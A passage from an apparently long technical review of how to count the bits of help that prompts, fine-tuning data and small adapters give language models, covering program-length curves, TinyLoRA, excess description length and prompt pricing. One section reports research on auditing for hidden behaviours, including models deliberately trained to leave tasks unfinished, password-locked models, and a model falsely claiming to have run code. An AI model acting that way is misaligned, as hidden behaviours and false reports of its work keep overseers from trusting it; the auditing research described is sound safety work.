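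The three kinds mostly take up different parts of the curve. Prompt programs make up most of the shortest points and bring modest gains, data programs cover the middle, and adapter programs are the longest. Adapters are so long partly because of LoRA's design. According to Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, LoRA's smallest setting still trains about three million numbers on a Llama model with eight billion weights, or some 48 million bits. This division of the curve may therefore reflect the methods people have tried more than the tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried a hybrid that stored a few batches of data and a few numbers to weight the training update from each batch. It didn't improve the curve, and they could not tell whether the curve was already close to the truth or the hybrid was a poor idea.

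### What the curves show

The experiments tested three models whose training data is public: SmolLM3, with three billion weights, and two versions of Olmo3, with seven and 32 billion. Most experiments used each model as it stood after the first stage of training, which is plain text prediction. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; English-to-French translation, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations; and IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys rules such as "use only lowercase".

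| Model after first-stage training | Task | Program length (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | School mathematics | 4,358 | 72.2% |
| Olmo3-32B | School mathematics | about 1.2 million | 78.4% |
| Olmo3-7B | Translation | 3,992 | 34.43 BLEU |
| Olmo3-7B | School mathematics | 5 million | 67.6% (its best) |
| Olmo3-7B | Following instructions | 25 million | 68.5% (its best) |
| SmolLM3 | School mathematics | 50 billion | 58.4% (its best) |

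Without any examples, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems, and Olmo3-7B scored 22.63 BLEU on translation. For Olmo3-32B, a program of about half a kilobyte was enough to reach 72.2%. The next six percentage points took about 275 times as many bits.

The Python script for a prompt program takes up 3,704 bits by itself. If the 4,358-bit program for mathematics is a prompt program, as most of the shortest ones are, its compressed prompt accounts for only 654 bits. The same subtraction leaves 288 bits for translation. Whether to count the whole program or only the prompt as the elicitor's contribution depends on whether the script counts as help, and for mathematics the two figures differ by a factor of nearly seven. In the longer programs, the script makes almost no difference.

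The true complexity for SmolLM3 is probably far lower than the estimated 50 billion bits. Three billion weights at 16 bits each come to about 48 billion bits, so a program of the estimated length could store a complete new set of weights and would not need the original ones. Taken at face value, the estimate gives the pre-trained model no credit for the last few points of its score. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the size of their mathematics training set at about 30 million bits. In principle, a program less than a thousandth as long could store that data and repeat the same training run to get the same weights. Their own data programs did not reach the score, perhaps because they used different training settings.

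### Before and after post-training

Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after pre-training to make it useful, such as training on good answers and on rewards. Vergara-Browne and colleagues drew the same curves for the finished versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B. The best scores of SmolLM3 rose from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% in following instructions. The program lengths changed much more than the scores. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the finished models' scores, whereas the pre-trained Olmo3-7B had needed millions of bits to reach that point. They conclude that pre-training makes a good score possible and post-training lets a shorter program reach it.

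Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that earlier practice could explain the collapse, because the developers of both models had included training data for GSM8K and IFEval in post-training. To separate this effect, the researchers repeated the comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They plot the curves but do not say in the text whether the collapse was as steep, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from practice on the same tasks.

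The comparison also covers more than post-training in the narrow sense. Between the first stage and post-training, SmolLM3 was trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens, or about 12.8 terabytes. Its post-training data was 150 gigabytes, or 1.2 trillion bits, before compression. Once the developer has supplied all this, an outside tester needs only a short prompt, and the count credits the finished model with everything the developer put in. That is right if the question is what the finished model can do for a stranger. Measuring what pre-training alone achieved requires counting the developer as an elicitor too.

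### Counting trained parameters

An elicitor can also limit the help directly by training only a few of a model's parameters. The number of trained parameters times the bits each one takes, plus the length of the script that applies them, gives another upper bound on R. Elizabeth Donoway and others took this approach in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025). They picked the parameters at random and measured how much training them closed the gap between the pre-trained model's score and its score after training on all parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relation between parameters trained and gap closed across different kinds of task and models of different sizes and families.

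At 16 bits per parameter, 10 to 100 parameters take up 160 to 1,600 bits, and 10,000 take up 160,000 bits. At 32 bits these figures double. The precision is an assumption, and training may put much less information into each parameter than its storage size. Donoway and colleagues use excess description length to count the bits that parameters absorb.

If the positions of the trained numbers are random, they add almost nothing to the program's length, because the program can regenerate them from a short seed. If the elicitor chooses them, each position in a model of seven billion weights takes up to 33 bits to state, about twice as many as the 16-bit value that goes there. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) fixed the number of trainable entries in a LoRA adapter and varied which ones they trained. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given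 answers, random entries did about as well as carefully chosen ones. With reinforcement learning on models that had not yet been post-trained, random entries brought no improvement, while entries chosen by looking at the training signal matched an ordinary adapter. In that case the positions are part of the help the elicitor supplies, so the program has to list them or include whatever it needs to work them out again.

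Morris and colleagues made the count extremely small with a method called TinyLoRA. It breaks each weight matrix into component directions and lets training recombine only the two largest. The recombination is a mixture of fixed random matrices, so training sets only the proportions of the mixture, which many layers can share. A program can compute the directions from the model's weights and regenerate the random matrices from a seed, so neither adds much to its length.

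Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Alibaba, got 91% of school mathematics problems right after reinforcement learning with 13 trained numbers. At 16 bits each, those numbers total 208 bits. The training sampled several answers to each problem and rewarded the correct ones. With supervised fine-tuning, the model got 83% using 13 trained numbers and did best with a million or more.

The GSM8K result leaves it unclear how much the 13 numbers added. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in their text and 88.2% in their main table, so the gain is either 15 points or about three. The harder tests in the main table, which include competition problems, are more informative. The models in this table trained on a separate set of difficult mathematics problems.

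| Numbers trained | Bits at 16 per number | GSM8K | Average of six mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.2% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 208 | 91.8% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 3,136 | 92.2% | 53.2% |
| 392 | 6,272 | 92.2% | 54.4% |
| 100,352 | about 1.6 million | 92.8% | 54.6% |
| 7.6 billion (all) | about 122 billion | 91.7% | 55.2% |

In this table, 208 bits produce about two thirds of the average gain from training every weight, and 3,136 bits produce about 87%. Morris and colleagues took the scores in the top and bottom rows from other researchers' work, so small differences in testing could change these percentages.

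An adapter of 208 bits is far too small to hold the answers to over a thousand test questions, or a method for solving them from scratch. It can only select one of 2^208 slightly different versions of the model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and only the style had to change, for example towards longer written working, which is known to help with mathematics. They hypothesize that reinforcement learning needs so few numbers because a reward is a sparse but clean signal. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model learn all the bits in a written solution, most of which are about wording, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit, which is entirely about the task.

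All the tests are in mathematics, and Llama models of similar size responded much less to tiny updates. Morris and colleagues suggest that similar problems may have appeared in the Qwen models' pre-training data. The 208 bits also cover only the adapter. A full program would have to include code for TinyLoRA, which is a new method and not a standard library, and the simplest scripts that Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote were ten times as long as the adapter. Even so, a program of a few thousand bits that adapts a model through its weights falls in the region of the curve where they had found mostly prompts.

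Researchers who want to store many fine-tuned versions of one model have estimated the same quantity by training all the weights and then compressing the difference between the old and new weights. Liu, Xiao and colleagues' BitDelta (2024) compresses this difference to about one bit per weight with little loss of performance, which they take as a sign that fine-tuning adds little information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that this is still a lot. For SmolLM3 it comes to three billion bits, about a hundred times the size of the mathematics training set. The compressed update is a valid upper bound on the information fine-tuning supplied, but the training data give a much tighter one.

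### Comparing with a control

A count of trained parameters is more informative when compared with the count for a similar model or behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used this comparison in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* to look for behaviours that a model shows only in rare circumstances. They trained a random fraction of a LoRA adapter on blatant examples of a behaviour and divided the resulting score by the score from training the whole adapter. If a model already had the behaviour, training a small fraction of the adapter should have been nearly as effective as training all of it.

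One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. In a large automated search, earlier researchers had found prompts that lead it to claim it has run code when it can't, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adapter's numbers, the false claims about running code reached 64% of their level with the whole adapter trained, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. The model learned all three behaviours when they trained the whole adapter, and none when they trained too few of its numbers.

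A single budget can therefore make every behaviour look absent or every behaviour look present, and researchers have to find the informative budgets in between by trial. The best budget also varied between models. For most of the models that Kane and colleagues deliberately gave a hidden behaviour, a budget of 3–10% of the parameters best separated them from the controls, but a model trained to leave tasks unfinished needed 10–50%. When they compared these models with one another instead of with controls, the method identified the right behaviour in four out of five cases. They didn't test it against other methods in a realistic audit. They also studied how readily a model shows behaviours it is known to be capable of, whereas the crediting rule is for deciding whether a model has a capability.

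### What the program length leaves out

Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that leaving libraries out of the program's length invites abuse. They say they avoided this, and that the most unusual library they used does arithmetic coding with language models. An outsider can trust a reported length only if it comes with the list of libraries.

Leaving out the search that found each program doesn't undercount the information supplied, because whatever the search discovered had to fit inside the final program. But it hides what the elicitor needed. The instruction-following task had no training set with example answers, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues had a 32-billion-weight reasoning version of Olmo3 write ten answers to each of 15,000 prompts. They kept the correct ones, about 37,000 after removing duplicates. An elicitor without a stronger model and an automatic way of checking its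 answers could not have found the same programs. The count also leaves out the programs' running time.

The largest omission is still N, the task's complexity without any model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues assume that school mathematics is very complex and consider this plausible. Their best score from random weights, 1.1%, is poor evidence for it. Their methods included retraining all the weights, yet they missed a set of seven billion weights that scores 67.6%, which must exist because they produced one from the pre-trained model. They might equally have missed a much shorter program.

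### The dispute over saturation

The main objection to the superficial alignment hypothesis is that a small amount of help does not bring out everything a model can do. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) makes this objection, as does Nathan Lambert, who works on post-training. As Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe the argument, if a model already had the knowledge and capabilities for a task, a few examples should be enough for it to reach its best performance. But on many tasks, performance keeps improving with large amounts of fine-tuning or post-training, so the hypothesis must be incomplete.

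They reply that the definition should include the score. A task can need only a short program to reach 72% but a long one to reach 90%, so it is superficial only with respect to a score. Their data fit this. Olmo3-32B reaches 78.4% in mathematics with a program the size of one photograph, and none of their longer programs did substantially better. They suggest that higher scores may need considerably more information. The crediting rule can accommodate this because it assigns credit separately at each score.

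The reply saves the hypothesis partly by loosening it. The new version is that many complex tasks of practical interest need only a relatively small program to reach a relatively high score. Since Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how small or how high, a result showing that some task keeps improving with more data can't count against the new version. The critics' evidence still bears on the stronger claim they were attacking, that post-training only changes a model's style.

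Lambert is less opposed to the idea of unlocking than his place in this dispute suggests. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he calls the hypothesis wrong but describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviours that the base model already has. He compares it to Formula 1, where a team can gain more from refining a car during the season than from the new chassis it started with. In one of his examples, OLMoE Instruct's average score rose from 35 to 48 between versions, with most of its pre-training unchanged. He rejects the word "superficial" because the gains can be large and extend to difficult reasoning tests.

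Lambert also discusses the best evidence for teaching, a mathematics dataset called OpenMathInstruct 2, on which fine-tuning kept bringing improvements up to 14.3 million examples. He replies that most of the gain came early in training, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now gets much further. Morris and colleagues found the same pattern with tiny adapters, where training on rewards succeeded with a handful of parameters and training on written solutions did not. The millions of examples therefore reflect the inefficiency of the teaching method at least as much as what the model lacked. An elicitor who had tried only supervised fine-tuning would have reported a far higher R for the same model and task.

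## Bits a model absorbs from fine-tuning data

A program that fine-tunes a model has to store the answers it trains on, including the parts that teach the model nothing. For example, two equally good translations of a sentence may use different words, and the program has to store the translator's choice. Donoway and colleagues try to separate the bits that improve a model's later predictions from the bits that don't. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), can be calculated from only the loss on each training example when it is first used and the finished model's average loss on a test set.

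### Alice, Bob and the price of the answers

Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice has fine-tuned her copy on a set of questions and answers, and she wants Bob to have the same fine-tuned model. Sending him the new weights could take billions of bits. But Bob already has the questions, and they have agreed on the training procedure, including the random seed, so Alice only needs to send the answers, or labels.

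Alice sends the labels in order by online coding, as Perez and colleagues did, except that she and Bob each start with a copy of the model whose capability is in question. The first label takes 6 bits if the model gave it a probability of 1/64 before fine-tuning. Alice encodes each later label with her copy after training it on the earlier labels, and Bob can decode it because he trains his copy in the same way. Fine-tuning often makes several passes through the data, but the later passes add no bits because Bob already has all the labels.

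This is prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential". The total number of bits Alice sends is the prequential codelength. With ℓ for the loss in bits, θᵢ for the weights after training on i examples, and xᵢ and yᵢ for the i-th question and label:

prequential codelength = ℓ(θ₀; x₁, y₁) + ℓ(θ₁; x₂, y₂) + … + ℓ(θₙ₋₁; xₙ, yₙ)

On a graph of the loss during the first pass through the data, it is the area under the curve.

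### From bits sent to bits absorbed

Some of the bits Alice sends describe accidents of her particular labels, which no model could have predicted. To remove them, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the finished model would still need to encode the same number of new labels from the same source:

EDL = prequential codelength − n × (average test loss of the finished model)

Suppose Alice sends four labels, which take 6, 2, 1 and 1 bits to encode, for a total of 10 bits. The finished model has a test loss of 0.5 bits per label, so it would need 4 × 0.5 = 2 bits to encode four new labels. The EDL is the difference, 8 bits.

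Now suppose another model needs eight labels, which take 6, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 bits to send, and also ends with a test loss of 0.5. Alice has sent 28 bits, and the finished model would need 4 bits for eight new labels, so the EDL is 24 bits. The second model absorbed three times as much information as the first, but testing them only before and after fine-tuning would show no difference, because both started at 6 bits per label and ended at 0.5.

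*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common shortcut that subtracts the finished model's codelength for the training labels. If the model has memorized those labels, encoding them takes almost no bits, so the shortcut subtracts almost nothing and counts the memorized labels as information in the model. EDL instead subtracts the codelength for new labels, which memorization doesn't shorten.

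Qiu and colleagues object that the shortcut gives only a rough estimate, because it provides no way to compress the model to that length and then recover it. The objection seems to apply to EDL too, although Donoway and colleagues call EDL a valid description length. Alice can send Bob 10 bits that let him rebuild the first model, but nobody has shown how to rebuild it from 8.

Requential coding does produce such a message. The student, which is the model Alice wants to transmit, generates candidate training samples from random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. A stronger model, the teacher, picks one candidate for the student to train on, and the message records only which one it picked. If the two models' predictions match, the teacher can pick the first candidate, and recording that choice takes almost no bits even when the data are as unpredictable as coin tosses. In tests by Qiu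 and colleagues on text and image models, the messages were often orders of magnitude shorter than prequential ones.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) connects this method to a formula like EDL's. The area between the loss curve and the final loss approximates the length of a requential message from a fixed teacher, if the teacher matches the true data and the student ends up matching the teacher. A teacher that stays only slightly ahead of the student could use fewer bits, so the area is probably an overestimate, according to the paper. In the eight-label example, the first label adds 5.5 bits to the EDL but left the model no better at predicting the second label. The 24-bit total is therefore more likely to be too high than too low as a measure of the information the labels had to supply.

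### What the theorems establish

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is never negative on average. The proof assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the same source as the test examples, and that no training step raises the expected loss on new data. At each step, the model has not yet seen the next label, so its expected loss on that label equals its expected loss on any new label. This loss is at least as high as the finished model's expected loss, so the differences add up to zero or more.

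The third assumption matters most. It holds for small enough steps on well-behaved loss functions but can fail when the steps are too large or when training continues until the model memorizes its data. It must also hold in the later passes, when training reuses labels and overfitting usually begins. Whoever runs the training has to stop early enough, or the EDL can be negative, which means fine-tuning made the model worse at predicting new labels.

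A second result is that the average EDL equals n times the difference between the average loss during the first pass and the final loss. In the four-label example, the average loss is 2.5 bits and the final loss is 0.5, so the EDL is 4 × 2 = 8 bits. This is an equality, although Donoway and colleagues present it as a bound on how much training improves the model, and it covers only part of that improvement. The loss fell by 5.5 bits per label, from 6 to 0.5, while the EDL is only 2 bits per label. EDL per label is therefore a lower bound on the improvement, which can be very large even when the EDL is small.

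The third result connects EDL with surplus description length, a measure Whitney and colleagues proposed in 2021. Surplus description length subtracts n times the lowest loss the model could reach with any weights, while EDL subtracts n times the loss it did reach. If the lowest possible loss in the eight-label example were 0.25 bits, the surplus description length would be 28 − 2 = 26 bits, against an EDL of 24. On average, EDL is never larger than surplus description length, and the two are equal when training finds the best possible weights. The lowest possible loss is usually unknown, but anyone with a test set can measure the loss a model reached.

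Donoway and colleagues show that the difference between the two measures, divided by n, shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, if the final loss approaches the lowest possible one. The total difference need not shrink. For example, it grows in proportion to √n if the gap in loss falls in proportion to 1/√n. The theorem as printed has a stray factor of n, which its proof corrects.

A single EDL measurement is also noisy, because it depends on which examples the dataset contains and on their order. The typical error in EDL per label shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, so it is about ten times larger with four labels than with 400. Unlocking should be easiest to see in very small datasets, but a tester who relies on them needs to average over many samples and orderings.

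### What the toy models predict

Donoway and colleagues illustrate EDL with several simplified learners. In the first example, a fair eight-sided die chooses the label for each of 1,000 questions with eight options. Sending each label takes 3 bits whatever the model has learned from the others, so Alice sends 3,000 bits. The finished model still needs 3 bits for each new label, or 3,000 bits for 1,000 of them, so the EDL is 3,000 − 3,000 = 0. EDL would still be zero if training made the model reproduce all 1,000 labels, as long as it kept giving equal probabilities to the options on new questions.

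The result also depends on the model's initial predictions. A model that starts out confidently favouring one option may need 5 bits per random label at first, and 3 bits after learning to spread its probabilities evenly. Its EDL is then positive even though the labels contain no information about the questions. Donoway and colleagues exclude this case by assuming the initial model is well calibrated, meaning its probabilities match how often it is right.

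The second toy model concerns rare sub-tasks. If 1% of the questions in an exam are in Latin, and learning Latin saves 10 bits on each of them, the average saving across the exam is only 0.1 bits per question. A low EDL on a mixed dataset can therefore hide a large gain on a small part of it, so a tester who cares about that part has to measure it separately.

The third toy model, named after the coupon collector problem, represents a task made up of many separate facts. Each training example teaches one randomly chosen fact, and test questions draw on all the facts equally. For K facts worth Δ bits each, the expected EDL is KΔ × [1 − (1 + u)e⁻ᵘ], where u = n/K. The table applies this formula to 100 facts worth 5 bits each.

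| Training examples | Facts the model has met | EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 39 | 45 | 0.90 |
| 179 | 83 | 267 | 1.49 |
| 500 | 99 | 480 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 0.50 |

EDL per example rises to a maximum at about 1.79 examples per fact and then falls. In the main text, Donoway and colleagues link this peak to full coverage of the facts, which takes about K ln K examples, or 460 in this case. But their appendix calculation puts the peak much earlier, when the model has seen only about 83% of the facts, and the gap between the two grows with the number of facts.

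The first row shows a weakness in the measure. After ten examples, the model has learned about nine and a half facts worth 5 bits each, or 48 bits, but the EDL is 2.3 bits. EDL counts what the model has learned only to the extent that it helps on as many new questions as there were training examples, and ten new questions will probably test only one of the known facts. EDL per example therefore rises early on because each fact becomes more likely to be useful as the number of new questions grows, not because the model learns more from each example.

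The last toy model separates the format of an answer from its content. Donoway and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that the loss on each falls in a straight line. Suppose a model has to learn a format worth 4 bits, which takes 4 examples, and a skill worth 8 bits, which takes 400. EDL per example is about 2 bits at 4 examples, when the model has just learned the format. It falls to 0.57 at 28 examples, rises to 4 at 400, and then falls again. A tester who stopped at 28 examples would see a falling curve and might conclude that the model already had the skill. They recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, or teaching the format separately, for instance with a few examples in the prompt.

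### Can one yes-or-no label carry many bits?

A single yes-or-no label can give a learner at most 1 bit of information about which rule governs the data, because the mutual information between the label and the rule can't exceed the label's entropy. Donoway and colleagues also claim, wrongly, that one such label can give many bits. They argue that the mutual information can be as large as the rule's entropy even when the label's entropy is small.

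The claim is true of individual labels. In the earlier example, where only one of 1,024 equally likely rules gives "yes", a "yes" carries 10 bits, although the average label carries about 0.011. If half the rules gave "yes" instead, either answer would carry 1 bit and leave 512 rules, and finding the right one would take ten such questions in total.

The formal statement in the paper has a related problem. It assumes that only one rule fits the observed label and that every possible label has the same number of rules behind it. There must then be as many rules as labels, so a yes-or-no question can only decide between two rules, and its label carries 1 bit. The paper also states that, without the second condition, one example can add no more to the EDL than the logarithm of the number of possible labels, which is again 1 bit. This limit holds for the average label but can fail for a surprising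 one. With 1,024 rules, the rare "yes" adds 10 bits, because it takes 10 bits to encode and leaves a model that predicts everything perfectly.

One example can unlock a skill whether or not this claim is true. The label in most fine-tuning examples is a written answer, and an answer of 200 tokens at half a bit each carries 100 bits. The model may also need very little information. Donoway and colleagues point out that "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example is enough to show which kind the user wants, and choosing among three equally likely kinds takes about 1.6 bits.

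That choice can save far more bits than it takes to specify. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly among eight ways of answering that disagree on every question. If it keeps doing so, it loses 3 bits per question, or 3,000 bits over a thousand questions. One 3-bit label would end the loss. The elicitor would have supplied only those 3 bits, and the model would have saved the 3,000 by using what it already had.

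### Falling and rising curves

Donoway and colleagues use "elicitation" only for unlocking. They predict that unlocking and teaching produce different curves when a tester repeats the fine-tuning with datasets of different sizes. In unlocking, EDL per example should fall steadily as the dataset grows, because the first few examples have most of the effect. In teaching, it should rise at first, while the model is still assembling the parts of a new skill. Relative to the improvement, total EDL should also be small in unlocking and large in teaching.

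The four-label and eight-label examples show both patterns. The table is based on the assumptions that the test loss after each label equals the number of bits needed to encode the next label, and that any further labels take 0.5 bits each to encode with the first model.

| Labels in the dataset | First model: EDL | First model: per label | Second model: EDL | Second model: per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
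| 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.0 | 9 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 8 | 1.3 | 20 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 24 | 3.0 |

The first model's EDL per label falls from the start, and its total stops growing at 8 bits. The second model's EDL per label rises until the sixth label. It would also fall eventually, because a model that has learned all it can from a task gains nothing from more labels. A falling curve is therefore informative only if the tester began with datasets small enough to show a rise.

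Donoway and colleagues tested these predictions in a companion study, *Bits That Count* (ICML 2026). They fine-tuned Llama 3 models with one to eight billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The two kinds of curve appeared across models and tasks, and unlocking a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably. In many cases, a few bits in a single example brought out a large fraction of a model's best performance.

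As a control, they shuffled the labels at random, so that each question was paired with another question's answer. The EDL fell to nearly zero, which is good evidence that the measure doesn't count memorization or training effort. Shuffling preserves the format of the answers and how often each one occurs, so the result also suggests that the models gained little from learning either in these experiments. The control doesn't show that an EDL of 24 bits is accurate, since a measure that was always 50% too high would pass the same test.

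In the most persuasive experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then fine-tuned it on a task that would otherwise have required teaching. The earlier training lowered the task's information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100 and turned the rising curve into a falling one. As with the password-locked models, the researchers themselves had put the skill in the weights. This is stronger evidence than comparing ordinary models that seem to know a task with ones that don't, because the same model is tested with and without the earlier training.

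### Bits per trained parameter

EDL also gives a way to predict when a small adapter will be enough. Dividing a task's EDL by the number of trained parameters gives the bits each parameter has to absorb. Above some threshold, training an adapter such as LoRA gives worse results than training all the weights. Donoway and colleagues report a threshold of about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for unlocking and more than 1 bit for teaching. For an adapter with a million parameters, that means 10,000 to 100,000 bits for unlocking and over a million for teaching.

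For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on controlled datasets of facts, such as the capital of a country, and found that the models could store at most 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a similar capacity for adapters, 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter on a small model and 2.0 to 2.5 on Qwen2.5. An adapter of ordinary size for a model with seven billion weights has about 40 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

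The teaching threshold is fairly close to this storage limit, so the adapters may do worse in teaching because they run out of capacity. That can't explain their results in unlocking, where they fall behind full fine-tuning with at least 95% of their capacity unused. If parameters only stored bits, it shouldn't matter whether the bits taught a new skill or pointed to an old one. Donoway and colleagues treat the thresholds as observations and leave their theoretical basis open.

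One possible explanation is that an adapter in unlocking needs enough adjustable directions to reach the skill, however few bits it takes to specify which way to move. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly describes each trained parameter as a way of accessing knowledge the model already has. The explanation would fit the finding that training 10 to 100 parameters can close up to half of the performance gap. But it would mean that bits per parameter measures different things in the two cases, so the thresholds would be a rule of thumb rather than a physical limit.

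The choice of layers also affects how much an adapter can store. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* found that adapters on feed-forward layers stored 1.5 times as much as adapters on attention layers with the same number of parameters, and more than four times as much on the smallest Qwen2.5 model. This difference is much smaller than the roughly hundredfold gap between the two thresholds, but it is enough to make the verdict unreliable for a task whose threshold comes out between 0.1 and 1.

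### What Alice sends for free

The protocol counts only the bits Alice needs to send the labels. It doesn't count the questions, which Bob also gets and which can contain a great deal of information. Suppose a training question reads "The vault opens with 4921: true or false?" and the label is "true". The label takes about 1 bit, but the four-digit code in the question contains 13.3 bits. If a thousand such questions were about different vaults and half of them gave a wrong code, the labels would take at most about 1,000 bits, while the 500 correct codes would contain about 6,600.

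A label that the model already predicts with certainty doesn't change the weights, which limits how much the model can learn this way. But even a slightly surprising label changes them, and the content of that change depends on the whole question. A tester who measured the elicitor's help with EDL would therefore credit the model with information that came from the questions. The data programs of Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid this problem because a program has to contain everything it trains on, which is partly why their estimates are longer.

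The protocol also doesn't count information that Alice supplies through the training procedure. If she tries 1,024 random seeds and tells Bob to use the best one, she has passed him up to 10 uncounted bits. EDL also depends on the procedure, even when the data and the final model are equally good. Models usually train on batches, and Alice has to encode a whole batch before either copy learns from it. If the first model in the examples had received its four labels in a single batch, each might have taken about 6 bits to encode. Alice would have sent 24 bits instead of 10, and with the same final loss the EDL would have been 22 bits instead of 8.

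Donoway and colleagues give a similar example in which a learning rate ten times lower makes a model improve more slowly, so that encoding the later labels takes more bits, even though the model may end at the same loss. They consider this dependence on the training procedure a feature, since some procedures extract information less efficiently than others, and they advise keeping the procedure fixed in any comparison. That is reasonable advice for studying learning, but when the aim is to credit a model with a capability, the dependence means that a clumsy elicitor can make a skill the model already had look as though it had to be taught.

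The prequential codelength is the safer figure for the crediting rule. A program that stored the questions, the encoded labels and the training script would produce the fine-tuned model, so its length is an upper bound on the bits the task needs given the model. EDL is not guaranteed to be an upper bound, because no known program of that length produces the fine-tuned model. It is better suited to comparing two models, or two stages of one model, under the same procedure.

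EDL also doesn't measure how a model makes its predictions, so a shortcut that works on the test questions counts as much as a general method. It leaves out information that the model absorbs but that doesn't help with new questions, such as a password in one training example. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* measured this kind of storage directly by planting secrets in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning stored most of the bits in the secrets. GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, reached the same accuracy without storing them, and with about a third as much information specific to the training data. EDL can't yet be used for that comparison, because Donoway and colleagues define it only for supervised fine-tuning, where every example has a label to encode.

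## What prompts, demonstrations and rewards contribute

Most elicitors type an instruction, paste in worked examples, or train a model by rewarding right answers, rather than writing compressed programs or tracking losses during fine-tuning. To apply the crediting rule to this help, someone has to work out how many bits each piece contains.

### The price of a prompt

Suppose an elicitor writes, "Solve the problem step by step and put the final answer in a box." The prompt has 65 characters, or 520 bits at eight bits each. If each of the 14 words and the full stop is one token from a vocabulary of 128,000, the prompt takes about 255 bits. Both figures are calculated as if every string, including gibberish, were equally likely. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the number of possible prompts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the prompt's length. That number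 is so large that a statistical guarantee covering every possible prompt can be uninformative, especially when there are few questions to test the prompts on.

A language model can give a better count of the information in a prompt, because it gives ordinary sentences a much higher probability than gibberish. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) measures prompts this way and gets tighter guarantees for prompts that have a high probability under a language model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do the same when they compress prompts with the model they are testing. If the model gives each of the 15 tokens a probability of about 1/8, the prompt counts as about 45 bits. A string of 15 unrelated tokens, of the kind an automated search might find, would still count as about 255 bits.

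The information an elicitor supplies can also be measured by the length of the shortest explanation that a well-informed reader would understand. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, use this idea to estimate how far image classifiers have overfitted to a test set that thousands of teams have reused. They count the bits an expert referee would need to reproduce a classifier. Like Rip van Winkle, the referee has been asleep since the test set was created, so he knows everything discovered before then but nothing discovered since.

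The referee knows only what was known before the test set was created, so the description must spell out anything newer. He would understand "train with momentum 0.9" because momentum is older than the test set. He would not understand "use batch normalization", a later technique that may have become popular because it did well on that same test. Arora and Zhang therefore write out its formula as a small graph, which takes about 100 bits. They count English at either 1 bit per character, close to published estimates for ordinary writing, or 10 bits per word, enough to pick one word from a controlled vocabulary of 875. Their description of ResNet-152, a network with 152 layers, takes between 426 and 1,032 bits. The lower figure assumes that the referee already knows AlexNet, an earlier network.

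The table applies these rules to the elicitor's sentence.

| Way of pricing the prompt | Bits |
|---|---|
| Raw text, 8 bits per character | 520 |
| Raw tokens, 17 bits each | 255 |
| Informed reader, 10 bits per word | 140 |
| Informed reader, 1 bit per character | 65 |
| The model's own predictions, assuming 3 bits per token | 45 |
| Its position in an agreed list of 1,024 prompts | 10 |

The last row applies only if the list is older than the test. If "step by step" became a stock phrase because it raised scores on the test now in use, Arora and Zhang's referee does not know the phrase, and its words count as information the elicitor supplied.

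The crediting rule should measure the information in a prompt by its code length under the model's own predictions, or under any shorter code that needs no outside knowledge. Arora and Zhang's measure relies on a referee with outside knowledge, so a description can cite a book he has read by its ISBN and page number, and an ISBN takes at most 43 bits. By that standard, an elicitor who pasted a whole French–English dictionary into the prompt would be counted as supplying only 13 digits, and the model would get credit for the vocabulary. Yet a program that had only the ISBN and the model's weights could not translate anything unless the weights already contained the dictionary. The referee-based measure is better suited to its original purpose, which is to limit how much a description could have picked up from the test.

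### Choosing one prompt among many

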